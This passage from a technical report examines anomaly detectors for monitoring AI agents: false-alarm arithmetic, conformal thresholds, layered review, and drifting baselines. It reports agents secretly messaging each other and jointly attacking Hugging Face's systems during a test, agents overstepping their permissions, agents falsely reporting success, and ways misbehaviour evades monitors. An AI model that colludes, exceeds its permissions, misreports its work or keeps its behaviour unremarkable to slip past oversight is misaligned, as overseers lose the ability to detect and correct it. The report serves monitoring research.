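| Language-model judge (*StepShield*) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 47% | 15% | 2% |
| Combined distances, strict threshold (Naagarajan and Streif) | 57.6% | 5% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Combined distances, looser threshold (Naagarajan and Streif) | 63.2% | 10% | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |
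| Isolation Forest (Pathak and colleagues) | 96.8% | 23% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |

These values are uncertain because the false-positive rates come from small samples. SVDD flagged nine of 271 normal traces, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 6.2% for its false-positive rate. Its precision at a base rate of 1% could therefore be from 14% to 36%. Naagarajan and Streif had only 21 successful runs in this test. Their published precision implies two false alarms at the looser threshold and one at the strict threshold.

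### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' theorem to the same problem in software that searches computer logs for signs of an attack. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. In the paper's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

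Axelsson imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alerts would be real. The anomaly detectors in his comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times his target of 1 in 100,000.

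He also expected people to stop responding to alerts long before they ran out of time to check them. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on research from settings such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting a device when half of its alarms are false. An attacker can benefit, because staff used to false alarms may dismiss a real one.

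The required false-alarm rate depends on what counts as an event. Axelsson assumed that each intrusion affects one event, but he acknowledged that an impostor using someone else's account might affect many more. Similarly, a detector has several chances to detect an attack spread over several of an agent's steps, but it can also raise a false alarm on every normal step.

### False alarms add up over a run

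If a detector flags each normal step with probability a, and the steps are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With a false-positive rate of 1% per step, a normal run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of raising an alert. For the median run lengths in *From Anomalies to Failures*, the chance is 13% in customer service (14 events) and 30% in coding (35 events). For the longest coding run, with 250 events, it is 92%.

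Steps in the same run usually resemble one another, so the true figure may be lower. If all 50 steps always raised alerts together, the run's false-positive rate would stay at 1%. The run's rate can't exceed n × a, however the steps depend on one another. This limit is called the union bound. A rate of 0.02% per step therefore guarantees at most 1% over 50 steps, but a threshold that strict may miss many faults.

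Running several detectors at once also increases false alarms. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) simulated 12 independent signals for monitoring a language model and set each threshold so that two healthy calibration series, far too few for 12 thresholds, raised no alarm. On new healthy data, single signals had false-alarm rates of 4% to 58%, and at least one signal raised a false alarm in 98.5% of cases.

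Setting the threshold for whole runs is more efficient. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, record the highest score that each successful run reaches at any step. A run triggers an alert exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so a threshold that 1% of these maxima exceed gives a false-positive rate of 1% per run. This works regardless of how the steps depend on one another. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk the same way, as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

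In *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that help maintain machines, thresholds set one time window at a time missed the false-alarm target on engine data, while thresholds set on whole trajectories met it. In simulations with a target of 5%, the whole-trajectory thresholds escalated an average of 2.1% to 3.4% of a healthy machine's windows. This held only when the calibration machines came from the same population as the new ones.

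### Setting a threshold from held-out normal runs

A team can take normal runs that the detector did not train on and set the threshold at a score that only 1% of them exceed. Unlike the contamination setting, this doesn't require guessing how common anomalies are.

Conformal p-values make the method precise. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the version that uses separate training and calibration data. If a new run has the anomaly score s, and n held-out normal runs are available, then

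p = (1 + number of held-out runs that score s or higher) / (n + 1).

Suppose the support team holds out 199 runs, and three of them score at least as high as a new run. The new run's p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 0.02. If the new run is normal and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 2% chance of being among the top four. Flagging every run with p ≤ 0.02 therefore gives an average false-positive rate of at most 2%. This holds for an Isolation Forest, a Mahalanobis distance or an autoencoder, because the calculation uses only the ranks of the scores.

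This assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out runs and the new normal run is equally likely. Independent runs from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. It fails if the held-out runs are about parcels and the new runs are about customs forms, and it also fails for successive steps of one trace. Unnoticed anomalies among the held-out runs also cause errors, usually by raising the threshold so that the detector misses real faults.

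Among 9,990 normal runs, about ten will have a p-value of 0.001 or lower by chance, so a p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean that a run has a 99.9% chance of being anomalous.

### Unlucky calibration sets and groups of alerts

The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets a team might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that a team with an unlucky set can have invalid p-values for as long as it uses that set. With 99 held-out runs and a threshold of p ≤ 0.01, the false-positive rate averages 1%, but about one team in seven would have a rate above 2%. With 999 held-out runs, fewer than one team in 100 would. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but these miss more anomalies.

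The p-values also depend on one another because every new run is compared with the same held-out runs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. This matters when a team combines a day's p-values to test whether anything went wrong. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, can then raise far too many false alarms. When there are many runs, and three times as many new runs as held-out ones, a test meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of uneventful days raises one on 20.5% of them.

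The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the alerts, and the team does not need to know the base rate to use it. For m runs and a limit q, the team sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position i where the p-value is at most q × i/m, and flags the i runs with the lowest p-values.

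For the support agent, with m = 10,000 and q = 10%, flagging ten runs requires p-values of 0.0001 or lower. The lowest possible p-value with n held-out runs is 1/(n + 1), so the team needs at least 9,999 of them. With 999, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure would raise no alert unless at least 100 runs had that p-value, so ten anomalies would almost never trigger an alert, however extreme their scores.

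The Benjamini–Hochberg limit also applies only to the average share of false alarms, so on some days the share will be above the limit. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the share itself that hold at many thresholds at once.

### How many normal runs does a low rate require?

If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent normal runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a detector raises no false alarm in 300 normal runs, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a false alarm, and showing that it is below Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

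Even if SVDD had flagged none of its 271 normal traces, its false alarm rate could still have been 1.1%, or 110 false alarms a day for the support agent. Estimating a rate takes more data than putting an upper limit on it. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value, a team needs about 100,000 normal runs, enough to produce roughly 100 false alarms.

Sadhuka and colleagues build this limit into their rule. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the rule needs at least 299 successful runs. With fewer, it sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alert. With 1,000, it lets only four runs exceed the threshold instead of ten, to allow for an unlucky sample. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* gives a simpler but looser limit, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) to the target rate, where m is the number of held-out runs and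 δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 runs and δ = 5%, this adds 4.3 percentage points, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate might give a rate as high as 5.3%.

None of these rules limits the number of missed anomalies. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which warns of failures during an agent's run, used a false-alarm budget of 10%. In 25 of its 48 experiments, it raised no alert on any test trace. The detector sorted partial traces into a few risk levels, and so many successful traces reached the highest level that alerting on that level would have exceeded the budget. A detector that uses only a few counts could have the same problem if many normal runs share the highest score. In *PrefixGuard*'s clearest success, on a customer-service benchmark, it caught 83.7% of failures with a false-positive rate of 8.8%.

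### Weighing a miss against a review

A team that knows what a missed anomaly costs (L) and what a review costs (c) can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. If reviewers recognise every real anomaly and act in time to prevent the loss, the expected cost per run is

c × (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR) + L × π × (1 − TPR).

Suppose a review costs $5 and a leaked address costs $1,000. With ten leaks a day and no detector, the support team would lose $10,000 a day. With SVDD's rates, it would spend about $1,700 on reviews and lose about $360 to missed leaks. With the Isolation Forest's rates, the reviews alone would cost about $11,700, so the team would lose less money without the detector.

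Reviewing a group of alerts is worthwhile if its precision multiplied by L exceeds c. For SVDD's alerts, a miss has to cost at least $177, and for the forest's about $1,200. But a good average can hide a final batch of alerts that isn't worth reviewing. The team should keep lowering the threshold only while the extra detections pay for the extra false alarms, which is the case while

increase in TPR / increase in FPR > c × (1 − π) / ((L − c) × π).

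Here the right-hand side is about 5. Flagging one more percentage point of normal runs adds 100 reviews, which cost $500, so it is worthwhile only if the detector also catches at least five more percentage points of anomalies.

Teams often can't estimate the harm from a missed anomaly, but they know how many alerts they can review. If the support team has time for 100 reviews a day, it can flag the 100 highest-scoring runs. Since there are only ten anomalies, precision can't exceed 10%, however good the detector is.

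*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses this kind of budget to test how well monitors catch false successes, where an agent reports finishing a task that it failed. Reviewing the 10% of runs that a supervised detector scores highest would find 72% of false successes, and half of the reviewed runs would be false successes. With the same budget, the best language-model judge would find 13%. With a 5% budget, the detector would find 51% and the judge 6%. The 50% precision at the 10% budget implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes. If only 1% were, reviewing 10% of runs could not give a precision above 10%.

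A team can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. If two alerts about the same user were independent, the second would multiply the ratio of real to false alerts by TPR/FPR again. At SVDD's rates and a base rate of 0.1%, this would raise precision from 3% to 46%. But the alerts may not be independent, since a customer with an unusual but legitimate business may trigger false alarms repeatedly, and waiting also gives an attacker more time.

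### Sending alerts to a second stage

Many systems have a language model review a low-compute detector's alerts before a person sees them. If the two stages make independent errors, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. The table applies this to the support agent's 10,000 daily runs. The last row assumes a less selective reviewer, based on the LumiMAS test, where a language model kept 89% of the correct alerts and 36% of the false ones.

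| Method | Anomalies caught (of 10) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVDD alone | 9.6 | 332 | 3% |
| *StepShield*'s judge alone | 9.5 | 559 | 2% |
| SVDD, then the judge, with independent errors | 9.2 | 19 | 33% |
| SVDD, then a reviewer as selective as LumiMAS's | 8.5 | 119 | 7% |

The result depends mostly on how well the second stage handles difficult cases. Normal runs that reach it are already unusual, so it may misjudge them more often than ordinary runs, and 33% is probably too optimistic. The second stage has to be tested on alerts from the first, because a false-positive rate measured on all normal runs is a poor substitute.

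A first stage also saves time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports about 4 seconds for a language-model review and about 1 millisecond for its small detector. Reviewing all 10,000 runs one after another would take 11 hours, while reviewing only SVDD's alerts would take 23 minutes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost from the tokens it reads and writes, and notes that written reasoning can multiply the tokens written by ten to a hundred or more. For a trace of 50 equal-length steps, a model that rereads the whole trace after each step reads about 25 times as much text as one that reviews it once at the end.

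The second stage can't catch an anomaly that the first stage missed. If the support agent's wrong-order run has an ordinary score, it isn't passed to the language model, even if the model would have detected the mismatched order number. The first stage therefore needs a looser threshold than it would have alone, and the second stage removes the additional false alarms.

Checking a random sample of unflagged runs can reveal frequent misses but not rare ones. If 300 sampled runs contain no anomaly, up to 1% of unflagged runs could still be anomalous, or almost 100 a day. The support agent has only ten anomalies in total, so the sample gives almost no information about how many of them the detector missed.

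### Google's layered detector

Google sells a system of this type, Agent Anomaly Detection, for agents on its cloud platform. PYMNTS's *Google Brings All Enterprise AI Agent Tools Under One Roof* reported in April 2026 that it combined statistical models with a language-model judge. The system was in private preview in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*.

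Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, statistical and small machine-learning models scan all sessions and flag unusual ones. The second examines the flagged sessions and produces a plain-language explanation of the result. The third can examine individual tool calls and their parameters.

In Help Net Security's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has listed the whole catalogue. No step produces an error, but the first layer flags the number of repeated calls. The second classifies the pattern as systematic copying and reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%. The analysis runs outside the live agent, so it doesn't delay the request, but an application can use the findings to block later tool calls.

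Google Cloud's overview gives no detection or false-positive rates. The 95% in the example is the system's own estimate, and a team would need to check how many findings given that probability turn out to be real. If the first layer mainly uses call volumes and repetition, a single wrong lookup might never reach the language model.

### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

In October 2026, the data company Snowflake published a rare count of what reviewers found when they checked an agent monitor's alerts. Unlike the three methods in this report, Snowflake's detector uses language models to read the sequence of actions and look for dangerous activity, mainly cyber misuse by users. The company was reporting on its own system, using its own employees' sessions.

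Reviewers confirmed 21 of 610 flagged sessions (3.4%) as real detections. They judged 561 to be authorised engineering or security work, left 26 open for lack of context and listed two as possible detections. Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be 8%. Much of the legitimate work looked risky because it involved activities such as checking permissions or reviewing defences. Snowflake says the figures do not represent accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sessions. For the same reason, the figures cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

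A rewritten version of the post, also from October, omits these figures and describes a two-stage system. A small model screens every trace, and a larger one assesses the flagged traces using additional context, such as each employee's permissions. In about 6,000 sessions by security testers, the system initially found risky activity by every tester, but it raised no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. In about 12,000 traces from other engineers, it flagged three people, and Snowflake confirmed one case, in which an agent had shut down processes for all users of a shared workspace.

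Three cases, of which one was confirmed, are too few to estimate precision, and a count of people isn't comparable with a count of sessions. Snowflake says it now processes about 18,000 traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than about 36. A small team could review that many alerts, but a low alert rate can also mean that a detector misses a lot. To look for misses, the company had three other language models review every trace and sent their disagreements to people. It doesn't report how many missed cases this found, and a fault that all three models overlooked would not have reached a human reviewer.

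## Is unusual behaviour the same as harmful behaviour, and does normal stay the same?

An Isolation Forest, a Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder all measure how unusual a run is, and none of them measures harm. A team that uses them to find harmful runs relies on three assumptions:

- Harmful runs are rare.
- Harmful runs differ from ordinary ones in the features that the team measures.
- Future runs resemble the reference data.

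### Four kinds of run

Suppose the support agent completes 10,000 runs in a day and ten of them are harmful. The table uses invented counts to show how many of these runs are unusual, harmful, both or neither.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The agent looks up the order in the ticket and replies with the delivery date (9,896 runs) | The agent looks up another customer's order and puts that customer's address in the reply (4 runs) |
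| Unusual | A shop owner asks about 60 missing parcels, so the agent makes 60 lookups (94 runs) | A planted instruction makes the agent export thousands of customer records (6 runs) |

A detector that flagged every unusual run and nothing else would raise 100 alerts. Only six would be for harmful runs, so its precision would be 6%, and it would miss four of the ten harmful runs. Better anomaly detection couldn't improve these figures, because this detector already identifies unusual runs perfectly.

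Unusual but harmless runs are common in real use. In the coding-agent records behind *TraceLab* (2026), a session had just over nine user requests on average, but the 99th percentile was 137. Each request took about eight steps and 11 tool calls on average, so a session of 137 requests could involve about 1,500 tool calls. A detector that flagged the longest 1% of sessions would probably flag mostly harmless sessions in which the user had a lot of work to do.

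An agent can also do harmful things routinely. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents stay within their permissions, running each task four times. ("Drift" here means overstepping those permissions, not changing over time.) On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of its runs on average. If a team took its reference data from such a task, overstepping would look normal and a run that stayed within the agent's permissions would look unusual. Checking runs against a written list of the records and tools each task permits would catch the overstepping, because the check doesn't depend on what the agent usually does.

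### When most of the agents join in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

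No one appears to have tested any of the three detectors on these traces, so their likely results can only be inferred. If a detector had used the 1,200 agents on the board as its reference data, it would probably have treated joining the attack as typical, since 58% of them did so. In an Isolation Forest, a subsample of 256 agents would contain about 149 attackers and 107 others. If one cut separated the two groups, the attackers would have an average anomaly score of 0.50 and the others 0.53, so the forest would rank the agents that stayed out of the attack as slightly more unusual.

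The result would be different if the reference data covered every agent in the test. With at least 20,000 agents, the attackers would make up no more than 3.5%. A subsample would contain at most about nine of them, and their average score would be 0.73 or higher, so they would stand out.

Using earlier runs as reference data might not have solved the problem either. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training had been leaving one another notes through the same software since May, so reference data from June could have included the behaviour a detector needed to flag.

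Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the attack with an anomaly-detection system that uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records. A combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. This system isn't one of the three methods, but the case shows why it matters which behaviour is used for comparison, because what was common among the agents on the message board was far from ordinary on Hugging Face's servers.

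### Harm that the features don't record

The wrong-order run shows that harmful behaviour can leave counts and timings almost unchanged. File access poses the same problem. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* points out that a log can show that an agent opened a file, but the agent's task helps explain whether it had a reason to. A security team may need to know both the task and whose permissions the agent used.

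A team can add features that capture some of this context, such as whether the order number matches the ticket, but only for faults someone has anticipated. More generally, an actor who stays close to normal behaviour will not stand out.

### What makes normal behaviour shift

Changing an agent's settings can make most of its runs look unusual, even if the model stays the same. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest level increased its average number of tool actions from 24.2 to 43.4. If the standard deviation were eight actions at both levels, a threshold that flagged the longest 1% of runs before the change would flag 53% afterwards.

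Replacing an agent's model can change how the agent works as well as how much it does. With the same surrounding software, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the built-in editing command and 4.6% through Python scripts. For GPT-5.5, the shares were 0.5% and 69.0%. A detector fitted to one model's tool use could therefore flag nearly every run of the other, even when both completed their tasks.

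The new model's behaviour may also depend on the session history it inherits from the old one. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a model that took over another model's history shifted its reasoning towards that of its predecessor. For example, when the larger Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it mentioned budgets less often and checked its work less often, almost down to the smaller model's level. The effect was weaker in web search than in shopping and travel planning. Reference runs that start with an empty history may therefore misrepresent a live agent that continues from its predecessor's history.

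Changes to instructions and tools have similar effects, even when they improve the agent. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and new versions of the instruction files that coding agents read. With the new version, the share of runs in which an agent took a newly required action rose by 23 percentage points on average. A detector fitted to the old runs might flag the new behaviour as abnormal, although the agent was doing what its owners wanted. New tools can cause even more false alarms, as Solomon and colleagues found when they added a weather tool to their trip planner.

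Users change too. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its programming agent, works in each turn before it stops. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Alert thresholds usually lie in the tail, where a team watching only the median would have missed the change. If the logarithms of the durations followed a bell curve, a 25-minute threshold that flagged one turn in 1,000 in October would have flagged about four in 1,000 in January.

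*Agent Drift* (2026) gives a median of 73 interactions before an agent's behaviour detectably changes, but the figure comes from simulated workflows, not deployed agents.

### Changes that nobody announces

A team may not know when a provider changes the model behind an API. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes by sending the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models. For each reply, they recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens.

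Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They couldn't confirm the changes because the providers that replied declined to give details. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test could detect a single step of additional training, so detecting a change doesn't show how much it would affect an agent.

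Some hidden changes do matter to users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's responses worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Retraining can make misbehaviour normal

The obvious response to a shift in normal behaviour is to refit the detector on recent runs. For a planned change of model, *Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends suspending the agent, discarding the old baseline, and building a new one before the agent resumes work. Keeping the old baseline could cause false alarms or give a false sense of coverage. But the agent is out of service in the meantime, and nobody can start the procedure without knowing that the model has changed.

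Ma and colleagues call this problem "trace expiration" and designed their escape rooms with it in mind. Their software can run the same kinds of task on a new model to produce fresh traces. A team could do something similar with saved tickets in a test copy of its system, provided the tickets still resemble what customers ask.

Routine retraining has a different risk, because it can make slowly growing misbehaviour count as normal. Suppose the number of customer records that the support agent opens per run follows a bell curve. The team sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average, which flags 0.13% of runs. The agent then starts opening records it doesn't need, and the average rises by half a standard deviation each month.

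If the team refits the detector every month on the previous month's runs, the detector will flag only about 0.6% of runs, however long the rise continues. With the original reference data, it would flag 50% after six months and 99.9% after a year. But it would raise just as many alerts if the increase were legitimate, for example because customers had begun asking about several orders at once. By keeping both baselines, the team can at least see the increase and look for the reason.

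No published study appears to have measured how often retraining hides misbehaviour in agents, but *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitoring system where this could happen. Users mark alerts as true or false, and the system adds the false ones to its examples of normal behaviour. If a user wrongly dismisses an alert, similar cases become less likely to trigger one. The system tests each proposed update before adopting it, but the test can catch this error only if its cases include the kind of misbehaviour that the user dismissed.

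### Separate baselines for separate agents

Comparing an agent with its own past can reveal changes that a shared baseline hides. Suppose one agent makes five tool calls per run on average, with a standard deviation of two, and another makes 50, with a standard deviation of five. A run in which the first agent makes 20 calls is 7.5 standard deviations above that agent's average. In a shared baseline with equal numbers of runs from both agents, the average is 27.5 and the standard deviation is about 23, so the same run looks ordinary.

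A separate baseline for each agent takes more data, because each agent has to supply enough runs. A new agent has no runs, and some agents don't exist long enough to build up a history. Help Net Security quotes an example of AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a security team might see the network traffic but struggle to tell which agent produced it. For short-lived agents, a baseline for each type of job is more practical.

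An agent's past behaviour is also a poor baseline if the agent has misbehaved from the start. Comparing it with other agents that do the same job can help, unless they share the fault because they run on the same model.

### Detecting the change itself

A team can also test whether the agent's overall behaviour has changed, without deciding whether any single run is anomalous. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as change-point detection, which looks for a shift from a baseline distribution while balancing false alarms against delay in detecting the shift.

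One of the oldest methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let zₜ be the average anomaly score on day t, standardised using the daily averages from a stable period. The team calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k cancels out small fluctuations, while a lasting increase builds up from day to day. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about ten days on average. If nothing changes and the daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 days.

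Averaging each day's runs can reveal shifts too small to notice in any single run. If 10,000 daily runs were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be a hundredth of that for one run. An increase of 0.05 standard deviations per run would then move the daily average by five of its own standard deviations. Real daily averages vary more than this because of weekends, sales and late deliveries, but averaging still makes slow changes much easier to detect.

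The comparison period also affects which changes a detector catches. In their hourly API checks, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 measurements with the 24 just before it. This works well for sudden changes, but it can miss a slow one because both sets shift together. Frequently retraining a detector creates the same problem. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline avoids it.

For planned updates, *RADE* (2026) proposes a simpler measure, the probability that two versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request:

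D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering or passing the case to a person. If the support team replays 200 saved tickets and 30 of them get a different outcome, D is 15%, and someone can inspect those 30. Because agents don't always make the same choice twice, the team should also run the old version twice to see how much it differs from itself. *RADE* notes that a change isn't necessarily a failure, and that the measure can't detect a different answer when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions reply to the customer but only the new one gives a wrong address, D doesn't change.

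A team that cares only about harmful changes needs at least some labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with a language model's judgements to estimate whether a system's error rate has passed an allowed limit. This avoids alarms about harmless changes, but the alarms for harmful ones can come late. In one simulation, questions became harder from step 200, and the error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the method it was tested against.

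### How well security teams say they can define normal

Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural monitoring, published a survey on this problem in November 2026. It covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew. Help Net Security reports that nearly half said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. IT Brew describes the finding more mildly, saying that 43.6% have a difficult time defining normal agent behaviour.

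The respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. About half of their organisations kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins.

Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in showing that companies need better monitoring. Respondents also gave opinions of their own organisations, not counts of the faults those organisations detect. Some answers are hard to reconcile, since about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities, a group that includes agents, than from people. The survey is reasonable evidence that many security teams find agent baselines difficult, but it doesn't show how well any detector works.

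### The case for looking for the unusual

Some failures fit the assumptions well. An agent stuck in a loop quickly takes far more steps than normal, and a sudden jump in the number of records an agent retrieves is just as easy to measure. Hunt, the chief product officer of Securonix, which also sells this kind of monitoring, gives the example of an agent that normally reads a few internal documents, then starts retrieving much more data from unfamiliar systems. If every action is within the agent's permissions, access controls won't stop it. Hunt accepts that the cause could be misuse or a legitimate change in how people use the agent, but either way someone should look.

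These detectors can also catch failures that nobody listed in advance, which rules written for known failures would miss. For example, if a software update makes the agent send every reply twice, a detector that tracks the number of replies can flag the increase.

The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect support. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June about port sweeps (searches for open network connections), on 5 July after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, and on 19 July about unusual API calls related to identities. The monitoring may have relied partly on fixed rules, so these alerts are weak evidence for the three detectors. They do show that agents can produce conspicuous activity in network and API records even when their behaviour is common among their peers. After the June alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test and advised that there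 was no need to stop it.

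## What have older fields learned about testing anomaly detectors?

Researchers tested anomaly detectors on tables, sensor readings, computer logs and network traffic long before anyone applied them to AI agents. In each field they found flaws in the tests that can make a weak detector look strong. Some, but not all, studies of agents have the same flaws.

### No detector wins everywhere

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested 30 detectors on 57 tabular datasets, covering subjects from disease diagnosis to financial fraud. They trained each detector on 70% of a dataset, tested it on the rest, and used default settings throughout. None of the 14 unsupervised detectors was statistically better than the others. Some neural ones did worse than much simpler methods, which Han and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training and tuning a network without labels.

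Clear winners appeared once the researchers controlled the type of anomaly. They fitted a statistical model to each dataset's normal cases, then altered the model to generate anomalies. Local outlier factor did best on anomalies that were unusual only compared with their neighbours. K-nearest neighbours did best on anomalies scattered across the whole range of values, and a one-class support vector machine did best on anomalies that formed a cluster. For every type except clusters, the best unsupervised detector beat most of the detectors that learned from labels. Knowing what kind of fault to expect can therefore help more than some labelled examples.

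How detectors rank on one or two agents is weak evidence of how they would rank on another. Pathak and colleagues tested two systems, and SVDD clearly beat the Isolation Forest on one but practically tied with it on the other. Ma and colleagues' results are less limited in this way because they compared 25 detectors on five backbones, but all their traces come from escape rooms.

They also found that labels helped more than in *ADBench*. The best supervised detector led the best unsupervised one by about 0.28 in AUROC, compared with about 0.20 on tabular data. Part of that difference may come from how they split their data, as explained below.

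### When one line of code solves the benchmark

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections of sensor and web-traffic data. They tried to find the anomalies in each of the 367 series in Yahoo's benchmark with a single line of code that flags a reading when its jump from the previous one exceeds a limit. This worked for 316 series, or 86%. They used the known anomalies to choose the best limit for each series, so the line isn't a usable detector. Still, the result shows that most of these anomalies are too easy to justify a complicated neural network.

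Wu and Keogh found other flaws too. In some NASA series, a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data. A dataset of New York taxi rides has five labeled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that should have been labeled, including Independence Day. A detector that found only those seven would score zero. Many anomalies in Yahoo's data come near the end of a series, so a program that always flags the last reading would often be right.

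Among the agent studies, Pathak and colleagues' is the most open to the criticism that its anomalies are too easy to find, because comparing two step counts finds half of them. Anomalies in the escape rooms are harder to find, but a list of failure rates for each kind of action would still outperform most of the detectors.

*TrajAD* reports a version of the position problem. In preliminary tests, language models identified the faulty step about 71.5% of the time, but often did not identify what was wrong with it. This may be because the dataset's creators preferred to insert errors in the middle of a trace. They then required a detector to give both the position and the content of the faulty step. Under this stricter rule, untrained models scored below 10% and their own detector scored 53.8%.

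### Credit for a lucky hit

Anomalies in sensor data often last for many readings. Under a scoring rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags any one reading in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch. Supporters of the rule argue that one alert is enough to make an operator look. But each false alarm still counts as only one reading. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

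Suppose that 10% of readings are anomalous, in stretches of 100, and a program flags 3% of all readings at random. It has a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95% chance of flagging at least one reading in each stretch. Its F1 is 0.05, but rises to 0.86 after an adjustment that counts a whole stretch as detected if any reading in it is flagged. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) credits Kim and colleagues with showing in 2022 that random scores can reach a near-perfect F1 with this adjustment.

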